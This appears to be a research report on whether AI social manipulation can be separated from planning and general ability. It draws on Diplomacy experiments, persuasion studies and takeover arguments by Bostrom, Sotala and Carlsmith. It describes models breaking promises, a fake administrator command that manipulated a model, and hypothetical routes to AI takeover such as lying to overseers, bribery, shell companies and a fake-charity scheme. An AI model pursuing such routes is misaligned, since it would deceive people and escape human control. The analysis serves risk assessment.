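The distance measures how much a player's probabilities of making each move differ from those of a human in the same position after the same conversation. The larger λ is, the closer Cicero's predictions are to how people usually behave, rather than to whatever would benefit them most.

Conversation affects Cicero's plans by changing which moves it treats as typical. In one test, Cicero, playing as France, proposed ending a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew its own fleet. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust Cicero, Cicero expected an attack and kept fighting.

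The planner did the strategizing and chose what to ask for, and the language model worded the request. Planning also improved the wording. Experts judged 37% of the messages high quality when the language model had the planned moves, compared with 29% when it had only the board and the conversation.

Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged a score of 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

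However, these results don't show how much the negotiating helped. Cicero evaluated its messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves and did not model how they might affect its relationships over a whole game, so it could take part in an alliance without planning how to maintain it.

### How much the talking helped

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play one another 180 times. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

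A copy of Cicero gained about 0.2 more supply centres with the best kind of messaging than with random messages, and the margin of error included zero. Playing as France rather than Russia gave it 2.8 more. Talking therefore seems to have mattered very little in these games, but the copies all used the same planner and may have had little to tell one another. People are less predictable, so Cicero could benefit more from talking to them.

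The researchers also ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20 of them. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves. A persuasion attempt counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that it hadn't already planned.

| Persuader | Success with humans | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
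| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero won most of its games even though its attempts to persuade people worked about half as often as those of human players. The software that detected persuasion was fairly accurate. Of the cases it flagged, 81% were genuine, and it found 72% of all the cases that occurred.

Distrust of machines could explain some of the gap, as these players may have resisted suggestions from Cicero that they would have accepted from a person. Unlike the league players, they knew that a bot was present, and they became good at identifying it. They labelled 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 of about 2,280 messages to one another.

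The measure also doesn't count suggestions of moves that the other player already had in mind. Cicero's planner looks for requests that its partner is likely to accept, which could make persuasion less necessary. An AI that notices the union leader already wants the licences gone can ask for his support without changing his mind. That is good strategizing, but a test of persuasion would not count it.

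Cicero doesn't seem to have won through deception either. Software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans, about half the rate for messages between humans. This comparison is shaky because only about half of the flagged commitments had really been broken. Still, people thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, so any honesty on its part didn't earn it much trust.

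In the human games, no version of Cicero played without sending messages, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 20 wins depended on talking. The evidence suggests that Cicero succeeded mainly because of its strategy. Its messages may have helped mostly by arranging exchanges that were already in both players' interests.

### Language models that do both jobs

Meta built Cicero with a separate planner, but a general-purpose language model uses the same network to plan and talk. Researchers can test such a model's planning separately by having it play Diplomacy without messages. *DipLLM* (2025) did this with a language model trained specifically for the game. The model won 22% of its games against a pool of opponents that included Cicero, while an evenly matched player would win at most about 14%.

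In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had ordinary language models play Diplomacy with and without messages. Each model played as France against six copies of a small model, and its score combined survival, territory and speed of victory. Without messages, o3 outscored Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points. With messages, the lead shrank to 0.65 points and was no longer significant.

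This result is surprising because o3 was good at staying on friendly terms with other players even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suggest that these friendships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory, in which case its social success hurt its strategy. But the benchmark had only 20 games per model, and a lead that is significant in one setting but not the other doesn't establish that the settings differ.

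The models also broke many of their promises, with average rates across four models ranging from 35% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. They usually kept promises to stay neutral but broke most promises to support an ally or join an attack. This could be deliberate, since a player gives up little by staying neutral, while support uses up a unit.

A player that breaks a promise may have made it sincerely and then changed its mind when a better move appeared. That is strategizing rather than deception, at least until the player conceals the change from its ally. Incompetence could also explain some broken promises, because the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. An AI grader judged the promises by comparing messages with moves, a method that can't reliably distinguish these explanations.

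In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues put a model in charge of Turkey, which every other player regarded as an enemy, and told it to improve relations using a particular tactic. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake command from an administrator succeeded 31% of the time. The target was always the same small model, so other models might respond differently. The fake command is also closer to hacking than to social manipulation, because it exploits a flaw in how the software handles instructions and wouldn't work on a human negotiator.

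### Trading with a dictator

Bargaining can look like persuasion when an AI deals with a single powerful person. Bengio and colleagues illustrate persuasion with a rogue AI that persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages, but this is at least partly a trade. A dictator who badly wants a missile defence system may accept the AI's offer of one even if the AI negotiates clumsily.

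The example also includes strategizing. Bengio and colleagues note that in a strict hierarchy, the AI only needs to influence the leader, who can influence everyone below him. The AI therefore chooses a country where one agreement gets it what would take hundreds elsewhere. Designing the missile defence is technology research, but how much help the AI can get in exchange depends partly on the dictator's alternatives. If another supplier sells a similar system, he can ask for more in return for his help.

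We can estimate how much persuasion contributed by asking whether he would have accepted the same offer from a dull but reliable arms dealer. If so, the technology was probably the main reason he accepted. If not, the AI's social skill made the difference.

But an AI is unlikely to seem as reliable as the dealer. The dictator can test whether the missiles work, and perhaps whether the software contains a back door, but he can't easily test what the AI will do in five years. Bengio and colleagues argue that a deal with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI could take over, because agreements depend on a balance of power.

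The bargaining example shows why. If the AI's fallback rose above 70 while the manufacturer's stayed at 30, no division of 100 would satisfy both, and the AI would do better on its own. The dictator could bring this about by helping the AI, for instance by giving it more data centres. If he foresaw this, he would probably refuse to help or demand some means of shutting the AI down. The AI would then have to convince him that it would still need him later, and a better missile system wouldn't convince him of that.

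## Whether social manipulation can be separated from other abilities

Whether designing a missile defence system and reassuring a dictator are separate abilities, as they seem to be, depends on which of the five senses of "separable" we mean. The table below applies each sense to social manipulation and planning.

| Sense | Social manipulation is separable from planning if |
|---|---|
| Definition | we can say what it is without mentioning planning |
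| Possession | a system can have either ability without the other |
| Training | developers can raise or lower it without changing planning |
| Measurement | scores on it vary independently of scores on planning |
| Risk | the danger it adds doesn't depend on how well the system plans |

Abilities that are separable in one sense may not be separable in another. "Having three equal sides" and "having three equal angles" have different definitions, but every triangle with one property has the other. Similarly, we can define persuading a customs official separately from predicting his reactions, but it might be impossible to build an AI that persuades well and predicts badly.

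A chess program plans ahead but can't persuade anyone, so planning can exist without persuasion. A chatbot, however, uses the same network for both, so training it to be more persuasive might also make it a better planner.

If developers can train the two abilities separately but their customers want both, every new model will improve at both. The scores will then rise together even though neither ability depends on the other.

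Money helps determine how many people an AI can reach. The risk from an AI's persuasion could therefore depend on how much money it controls, even if persuasion scores are unrelated to that amount.

### Whether superhuman manipulation needs general intelligence

A participant in the 2014 reading group on *Superintelligence* wasn't sure that an AI could be superhuman at manipulation without being superintelligent. Such a system might count as a narrow AI. But manipulating people that well might take so much general ability that the system would essentially be a general intelligence.

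There is a good argument for the second possibility. Persuasion always has a subject, and the people being persuaded ask questions about it. An AI has to know about cranes to talk a port's safety engineer into skipping an inspection, and some virology to talk a virologist into sharing a sample. Bostrom's threshold makes this requirement much stricter, because the persuaders the AI has to outmatch collectively know about nearly everything people care about.

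The argument is weaker for a single kind of manipulation. A romance scammer can use much the same script on thousands of lonely people, and an AI could become better at this than any human without learning virology. Such an AI would be dangerous, but it wouldn't have what Bostrom calls the social manipulation superpower.

Even if superhuman manipulation requires general intelligence, general intelligence may also not be enough for it. Lawyers have to be able to read, but many good readers would make bad lawyers. Similarly, a generally intelligent AI could be a poor manipulator, perhaps because it has had little chance to learn what works on people.

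Some evidence suggests that persuasion at ordinary levels of skill doesn't require every ability one would expect. When OpenAI's o3 couldn't see what its target knew and wanted, it usually failed to persuade a simple program but succeeded 51% of the time with people playing an assigned role. Moore and colleagues conclude that success at persuasion is "dissociable" from planning around other people's mental states. They suggest that o3 has learned which statements tend to go with which reactions, whereas people also understand how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. The evidence comes from one model in one game, and the skill o3 lacked is much narrower than general intelligence.

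### Social intelligence in people

Psychologists have argued about a human version of this question since 1920, when Edward Thorndike introduced the idea of social intelligence. *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability* quotes his definition, the ability to "understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". This is close to Bostrom's social manipulation because it includes managing people. David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, thought social intelligence was "just general intelligence applied to social situations".

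According to *Quantifying social performance*, early researchers largely gave up on measuring it within two decades because they doubted that their tests were valid. In the 1960s the psychologist Lee Cronbach called the approach "fruitless". When interest revived, researchers mostly relied on questionnaires in which people rate themselves. These are a poor measure of ability because a tactless person may not know that he is tactless.

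The best evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, combined 87 studies with 24,627 participants. They examined correlations between people-centred abilities, such as recognising emotions, and thing-centred ones, such as arithmetic and mentally rotating shapes. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

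| Abilities compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Thing-centred with thing-centred | 0.74 |
| People-centred with people-centred | 0.43 |
| People-centred with thing-centred | 0.29 |
| Social intelligence with emotional intelligence | 0.23 |

If Wechsler were right, we would expect people-centred abilities to correlate with thing-centred ones about as strongly as thing-centred abilities correlate with one another. The actual correlation is far lower, at 0.29, which means that scores of one kind account for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

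But the results don't support a single social ability either. Social intelligence correlated no more strongly with emotional intelligence than with thing-centred abilities, and different measures of social intelligence correlated at only 0.33 with one another. The tests may be part of the problem. Some gave very inconsistent results, and although Bryan and Mayer corrected for this, their correction can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Psychologists also disagree about whether emotional intelligence is one ability or several, as *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* explains.

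The larger limitation for this report is that these tests measure how well someone understands people, not how well they can influence them. Naming the emotion in a photograph of a stranger's eyes, for example, doesn't require getting the stranger to do anything. The results are therefore evidence about the psychological modelling in Bostrom's category, and much less about persuasion.

### What benchmark scores have in common

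AI researchers have borrowed factor analysis from psychology, treating each language model like a person who has taken many tests. The method looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If one factor explains most of the variation, the tests may all depend on a single general ability.

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. The factors were partly correlated (0.51 between comprehension and reasoning). The sample was small and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić, 2023) found a single general factor.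 A 2024 follow-up by Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

Later work mostly supports a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 common benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variation. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that most academic subjects cluster around one general trait, although college mathematics and physics do not.

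*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reaches a similar result with a related method. One component captured about half the variation in Epoch AI's benchmark data. A second, barely significant component separated models that were good at operating computers and completing office tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called this second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

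These findings don't show whether persuasion depends on the same general ability, because the tests hardly measured persuasion. Burnell and colleagues' tasks included summarising news articles, solving maths problems and spotting toxic comments, but none required a model to change anyone's mind. The benchmarks that counted most toward Epoch AI's general component cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. *ADELE technical blog* argues more broadly that factor analysis needs tests that cover all the relevant aspects of intelligence, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people.

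Even a perfect correlation between abilities wouldn't show whether developers can train one without the others. Epoch AI's post describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

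### Two abilities that follow a third

Two abilities can also look more closely connected than they are because both correlate with general ability. In an invented example, testers measure persuasion, planning and general ability in many models. Persuasion correlates with general ability at 0.90, and planning correlates with it at 0.85. General ability could therefore account for most of the 0.80 correlation between persuasion and planning, so that correlation doesn't show that they are nearly the same ability.

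Two scores that both follow general ability will correlate even if nothing else connects them. In this example, general ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 between persuasion and planning, which is nearly all of the 0.80. The partial correlation measures what remains among models with the same general ability:

(0.80 − 0.765) ÷ √[(1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.85²)] ≈ 0.15.

So if two models have equal general ability, knowing which is more persuasive helps very little in predicting which plans better. Persuasion and planning are nearly separable here, but neither is separable from general ability, which accounts for 81% of the variation in persuasion scores (0.90²).

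Testers would need many models to establish this. With 30 models, a partial correlation of 0.15 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5. Small errors in the original correlations could also change the result considerably. If persuasion and planning correlated at 0.85 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would rise from 0.15 to 0.37.

Real data on persuasion cover far fewer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on a policy. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The order was the same for an immigration policy, although those estimates were much less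 certain.

This order doesn't simply follow general ability. Grok 4 came last even though its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad expert-level exam. However, four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the gaps between neighbouring models were mostly small.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that gains in general ability have made models more persuasive. The newer models they tested clearly beat campaign advertisements, whereas the older Claude models in their earlier study had not. Their conclusion is plausible, but the newer chatbots also wrote at least twice as much per conversation, so some of the improvement may come from longer answers rather than greater ability.

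### What makes a model more persuasive

The strongest case for separability comes from experiments that changed models' persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They measured persuasion by the shift in agreement on a 100-point scale, as did later experiments comparing models with expert humans.

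They varied scale, post-training, prompting and personalisation. Scale is the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, when it learns to predict text. Post-training is the later stage that shapes how the model behaves. Prompting means giving the model instructions. Personalisation means giving it information about the person it is talking to, or training it to use such information.

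| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation | +1.6 points | Higher among models with identical post-training |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
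| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | +0.4 points | – |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. This is good evidence that persuasiveness depends on more than scale, but weaker evidence that developers can train persuasion alone. OpenAI doesn't disclose everything it changed between the versions, and the newer model may have improved at many other things as well.

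The reward model is a cleaner test. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion without altering the persuading model, so its ability to do mathematics or plan could not have changed.

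With this method, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That may be right, but GPT-4o, a much larger model, judged the small model's replies. The result therefore shows that an added component can make a system more persuasive, not that a small model on its own can match GPT-4o.

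Even without help, the small model had more than half the persuasive effect of GPT-4.5, which shifted opinions by 10.5 points in a later experiment. The small model was far behind GPT-4.5 in general ability, and its developers used roughly 1/280 of the computation estimated for GPT-4.5. This is evidence against a very tight link between general ability and persuasiveness at ordinary levels of persuasion, but it doesn't show what superhuman persuasion would require.

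Personalisation had little effect, never more than 1 point with any method. If persuasion depended mainly on modelling the individual, information about his politics, background and reasons for his opinion should have helped more. But an AI could learn much more about someone from his emails than from a few survey answers. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, so responding to what a person says may matter even if having a profile of him adds little.

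The number of factual claims did seem to matter, explaining an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions in the experiments. This somewhat supports the general-intelligence objection, because producing relevant claims on hundreds of issues takes broad knowledge. But the reward model and the instruction to use facts changed only how the persuading model used the knowledge it already had, and a model can have that knowledge without using it to persuade.

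The effect of prompting depends on the model. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction about facts and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, GPT-5 shifted support by 20.4 points with a plain instruction to persuade, more than any other model under either instruction. When told to rely on information, it shifted support by only 11.0 points, the least of any model under that instruction. A persuasion score therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a tester who tries only one prompt could rank the models wrongly.

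### The cost to accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They also estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. Developers who train a model to persuade could therefore make it less truthful without intending to. Smith and colleagues also found that AI agents told to persuade without fabricating often made false claims anyway.

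The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from false claims, though. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. More generally, among conversations with the same number of claims, they found no sign that inaccuracy made them more persuasive. Most likely, models make more mistakes when they produce more claims. If so, the loss of accuracy is a side effect that better fact-checking could reduce, and persuasion is less closely linked to deception than the figures first suggest. As in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the false claims also aren't necessarily lies.

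### How far the abilities come apart

We can define social manipulation separately from other abilities only if we narrow it. For example, we can define persuasion in conversation by how much it changes someone's opinion, without mentioning money, planning or lies. Bostrom's broader category is harder to separate because it includes bribes and blackmail. Some narrower definitions of manipulation still overlap with strategizing because they require a plan.

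At ordinary levels of skill, social manipulation can be separated from other abilities, in the sense that a system can have one without the other. Chess programs plan without persuading, Meta could build Cicero's planner separately from the part that wrote its messages, and o3 persuaded people despite failing a test of planning around what its target knew. At the level of a superpower, the separation probably works in only one direction. An AI could have great general intelligence and still be a mediocre manipulator, but it's hard to see how it could out-persuade the rest of civilization on every subject while knowing little about most of them.

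Training can separate persuasion from other abilities to some extent. Researchers have made models a few points more persuasive without changing their other abilities, although accuracy usually fell. They haven't shown that developers can remove the ability to persuade while keeping the knowledge and fluency that make a chatbot useful. Removing it may be much harder than increasing it, because a model that can explain the case for a policy to a student can give the same explanation to a voter.

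Testers can measure persuasion by itself, but it's still unclear whether the scores vary independently of scores for other abilities. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, nearly as high as the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category, so it would be surprising if persuasion were unrelated to everything else. But the results for Grok 4 suggest that the relationship isn't perfect. To find out, researchers would have to test several dozen models on persuasion, planning and general ability, with several prompts for each, and check whether differences in persuasion remain among models that are otherwise equally capable.

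## What the overlaps do to arguments about AI takeover

Even if such tests found that persuasion and planning vary independently, a persuasive AI might be far more dangerous if it also planned well. Skills that can be separated in test scores may therefore not be separable in the risk they pose, and some arguments about AI takeover depend on whether the risks are separable.

Bostrom's list of superpowers suggests this argument:

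1. Some abilities give great power to anyone who has enough of them.
2. An AI could reach a decisive level in at least one of those abilities.
3. That ability would be enough for a takeover, or the AI could use it to acquire the others.
4. An AI takeover is therefore possible.

To show that an AI takeover is likely, and not just possible, one would also have to argue that the AI would seek power and that people would fail to stop it.

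The overlaps matter most for the claim that one ability would be enough for an AI to take over, and some arguments about takeover don't depend on that claim. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* presents Bostrom's argument as starting from a superintelligence that outperforms humans in virtually every domain. Such an AI would already be excellent at persuasion, planning and making money, so it wouldn't have to use one of these abilities to gain another.

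### Bostrom, Sotala and Carlsmith

Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), argues that people who focus on superintelligence might miss a comparatively "dumb" AI that has only the abilities it needs to take over. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities, and his main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good an AI has to be at them depends on its surroundings, so skill at designing pathogens is less dangerous in a world with good defences against them.

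Sotala also considers outcomes short of a takeover. An AI has what he calls a major strategic advantage if it could cause a global catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. If two AIs are both preparing to take over, either might make an early attempt with a slim chance of success, because waiting risks letting the other move first.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes a six-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (1) By 2070, people will be able to build a certain kind of powerful AI system. (2) They will have strong incentives to do so. (3) It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems will seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. (5) This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently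 lost power. (6) That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

The systems he has in mind meet three conditions. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as persuasion, hacking or scientific research. They do agentic planning, meaning they use a model of the world to choose actions that would serve their objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning they model the world well enough to predict what would follow from, say, having more computers or being switched off.

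| | Ability required | Role of planning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Far better than the rest of civilization combined at a strategically important task | One of six superpowers | An AI takes control of the world |
| Sotala | Enough to do major damage, given the world's defences | Not among his main examples | Anything from ten million deaths to world domination |
| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power | A condition every dangerous system must meet | Nearly all humans permanently lose power, to one AI or many |

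Carlsmith counts devising military or political strategy as a task that brings power, but he doesn't treat skill at that task as agentic planning. A chatbot that writes an excellent campaign plan on request is good at strategy, but it is an agentic planner only if it makes plans to pursue its own objectives. Bostrom's strategizing superpower is a skill, so an AI could have it without meeting Carlsmith's condition for agentic planning.

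The planner can also be several models working together. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and the fourth divides the work into smaller tasks. Together they plan to maximise earnings, but none of them has that aim individually, so testers who examined them one at a time would find no agentic planner.

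Carlsmith also lists eleven factors that could help an AI gain power, or limit how much it gains. The table below shows six of them. He doesn't sort them by superpower, so the last column is an interpretation based on Bostrom's descriptions.

| Factor | Carlsmith's examples | Superpowers involved |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Shell companies, impersonating people | Strategizing, social manipulation, hacking |
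| Money | Stealing, investing, selling, influencing wealthy people | Hacking, economic productivity, social manipulation |
| Computing power | Hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing computers | Hacking, economic productivity, technology research |
| Human labour | Payment, promises, persuasion, coercion | Economic productivity, social manipulation |
| Social influence | Manipulating political debate, lobbying, backing particular politicians | Social manipulation, strategizing, economic productivity |
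| New technology | Better computer hardware, advanced weapons | Technology research |

Most of Carlsmith's categories describe what the AI would obtain, whereas Bostrom's describe what it would be good at. Carlsmith's arrangement makes some of the overlaps easier to see because it groups payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to get people to work for the AI.

### Whether more intelligence brings more power

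Bostrom expects a clever AI to become powerful, partly because human brains made our species dominant. He suggests that a superintelligence would be to us roughly what we are to mice.

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, asks what would follow if a superintelligence's relation to humans were like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice, but they don't control what happens to mice. Carlsmith, who is more worried about AI than Davis, makes a similar point about chimpanzees and mice. He adds that a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If so, human power depends heavily on culture, technology and cooperation, which an AI would have to acquire or access.

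*Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a reply to Davis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that the gap between AI and humans could be far larger than any gap between mammals. A computer could in principle run at least a million times faster than a brain. At that speed, an AI scientist could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Davis objects that speed only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same things. MIRI answers that saving this much time would be an enormous practical advantage.

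MIRI's reply works better for programming than for persuasion. Suppose the AI writes to the customs official and he answers the next day. By then the AI has had the equivalent of 2,700 years to think about its next message, but it has learned only what he chose to write. It can't make him read faster or trust it sooner. MIRI accepts a similar limit in science, where a discovery might have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator.

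Speed would still help the AI talk to a million people at once, and it explains much of AI's lead over the expert persuaders in the British experiments. But it helps much less when the AI has to wait for one person's reply. Davis's objection therefore seems stronger against social manipulation than against abilities an AI can practise without waiting for people.

Davis also argues that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of morality, because people distrust anyone who seems completely amoral. If an AI understands morality, he finds it hard to see why developers couldn't get it to behave morally. MIRI replies that one can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. Con artists, for example, often know exactly what their victims would consider decent behaviour. Manipulation may well require moral knowledge, but we can infer little from that about how an AI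 will use it.

### Adding up routes that depend on the same ability

Sotala's argument is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes could lead to catastrophe. This helps him answer critics who say takeover stories depend on too many specific details, because an AI that fails by one route could still succeed by another. But the total risk depends heavily on whether the routes would fail for the same reasons.

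In an example with invented numbers, an AI could take over through hiring, bribery, propaganda, lying to overseers or negotiating alliances, and each route has a 20% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Now suppose that every route requires the AI to be good at long-term planning, which has a 40% chance of being true. If it is, each route works half the time, independently of the others. Each route still has a 20% chance by itself (0.4 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one works falls to

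0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 39%.

Someone who estimated each route separately and combined the estimates as if they were independent would get 67%, because this method in effect gives the AI five separate chances to be a good planner.

| | Independent routes | Routes that all need planning |
|---|---|---|
| Five routes | 67% | 39% |
| Ten routes | 89% | 40% |
| Five routes, one of them blocked | 59% | 38% |
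| Five routes, chance of good planning halved | – | 19% |

When every route to takeover requires planning, identifying more routes adds almost nothing to the total risk, which can't exceed the 40% chance that the AI plans well. Blocking bribery barely lowers the risk, since the AI has four other ways to use the same ability. Reducing the chance that the AI plans well lowers the risk far more.

Overlaps between capabilities can make a takeover more likely than it would seem if each capability were treated as independent. Suppose a takeover requires persuasion, planning and skill at making money, and the AI has a 40% chance of being good enough at each. If these chances are independent, the chance that it has all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. If all three depend on one general ability, so that the AI has either all of them or none, the chance is 40%.

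Critics who multiply together the probabilities of a long list of requirements for takeover can overlook how the requirements overlap, just as people who add up a long list of routes can overlook how the routes do. Carlsmith avoids part of this problem by estimating each of his six steps assuming the earlier ones are true. But anyone estimating whether power-seeking would grow until humanity lost control still has to judge how far the AI's routes to power overlap.

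### Several moderate abilities or one extreme one

Suppose an AI's influence equals

persuasion × funds × planning,

where a capable human scores 1 on each. These numbers are invented too, and nobody has a scale on which an AI could plan exactly twice as well as a person. An all-rounder that scores 2 on everything has an influence of 8. So does a specialist that scores 8 on persuasion and 1 on everything else.

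An alarm that goes off when any ability reaches 4 would catch the specialist but miss the all-rounder, even though they are equally influential. If each of the all-rounder's abilities improved by only a quarter, its influence would almost double, to about 15.6, without setting off the alarm.

The comparison changes if the abilities combine in another way.

| How the abilities combine | All-rounder (2, 2, 2) | Specialist (8, 1, 1) |
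|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 8 | 8 |
| The weakest sets the limit | 2 | 1 |
| The strongest decides | 2 | 8 |

The alarm is well designed only if the strongest ability decides the outcome. Bostrom's claim that a single superpower is enough depends on the same assumption. It is roughly true of some small tasks, such as getting a parcel delivered, which someone with enough money can do without being persuasive. The effect of propaganda is closer to persuasiveness multiplied by reach, because a message affects only the people who receive it.

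An AI plotting in secret may be limited by its weakest ability. If it could talk a trade minister into anything but planned so badly that it asked her for the wrong thing, it would achieve little. Making it ten times more persuasive wouldn't help, though a slightly better plan might.

If an AI's influence is the product of its persuasion, funds and planning, the risk from persuasion depends on the other two, even when testers can measure persuasion perfectly. An extra point of persuasion adds funds × planning to the AI's influence. That product is 4 for the all-rounder and 1 for the specialist, so the same improvement on a persuasion test is four times as dangerous in the all-rounder. This may be why Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

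*Superintelligence 8* explains that Bostrom's argument that a narrow set of strengths could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe is about a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. An AI facing eight billion people and their own AI systems has opponents. Without opponents, an agent has much less need for persuasion and secrecy, so the argument doesn't show that an AI lacking those abilities could win against people who resist.

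### Turning persuasion into money and back

Bostrom could reply that a specialist AI wouldn't stay specialised, because it could use the abilities it has to acquire others. This reply depends on how hard it would be to acquire them.

To turn persuasion into money, an AI needs access to people who have money, a way to receive it, and a way to keep it. Suppose it persuades a thousand people to donate $50 each to a fake charity. The payment processor will want to know who runs the charity. The AI could persuade a volunteer to open an account in his own name, but he would then control the $50,000, and the AI would have to keep him loyal and quiet. Persuasion can therefore supply much of what the AI needs to get and keep the money, but not the judgment to stop collecting before the police notice.

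An AI with money can buy advertising or hire lobbyists and canvassers to persuade people, but it has to know which of them are good and explain what it wants without revealing why. It could instead improve its own persuasion, which would take computing power, research skill and a lot of data about how people respond. Carlsmith notes that even an AI that is good at improving itself may need trial and error, some of which involves waiting for real-world feedback.

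Conversion can also run in a loop, with persuasion raising money that pays for more persuasion. In a hypothetical example, an AI spends $100,000 on fundraisers and reinvests everything they bring in. If each dollar brings in 80 cents, the budget shrinks each round, and the AI spends $500,000 in total before the money runs out. If each dollar brings in $1.20, the AI has about $619,000 after ten rounds. The budget keeps growing as long as returns hold up, but they often fall once the most willing donors have given, so the growth can stall.

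*Don't Fear the Reaper* similarly argues that wanting to become more intelligent is not enough for an AI to improve rapidly if the tasks that make up intelligence are hard to improve. How fast an AI improves depends on the effort it applies and on what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further progress. Persuasion may be more recalcitrant than programming because feedback from people comes slowly.

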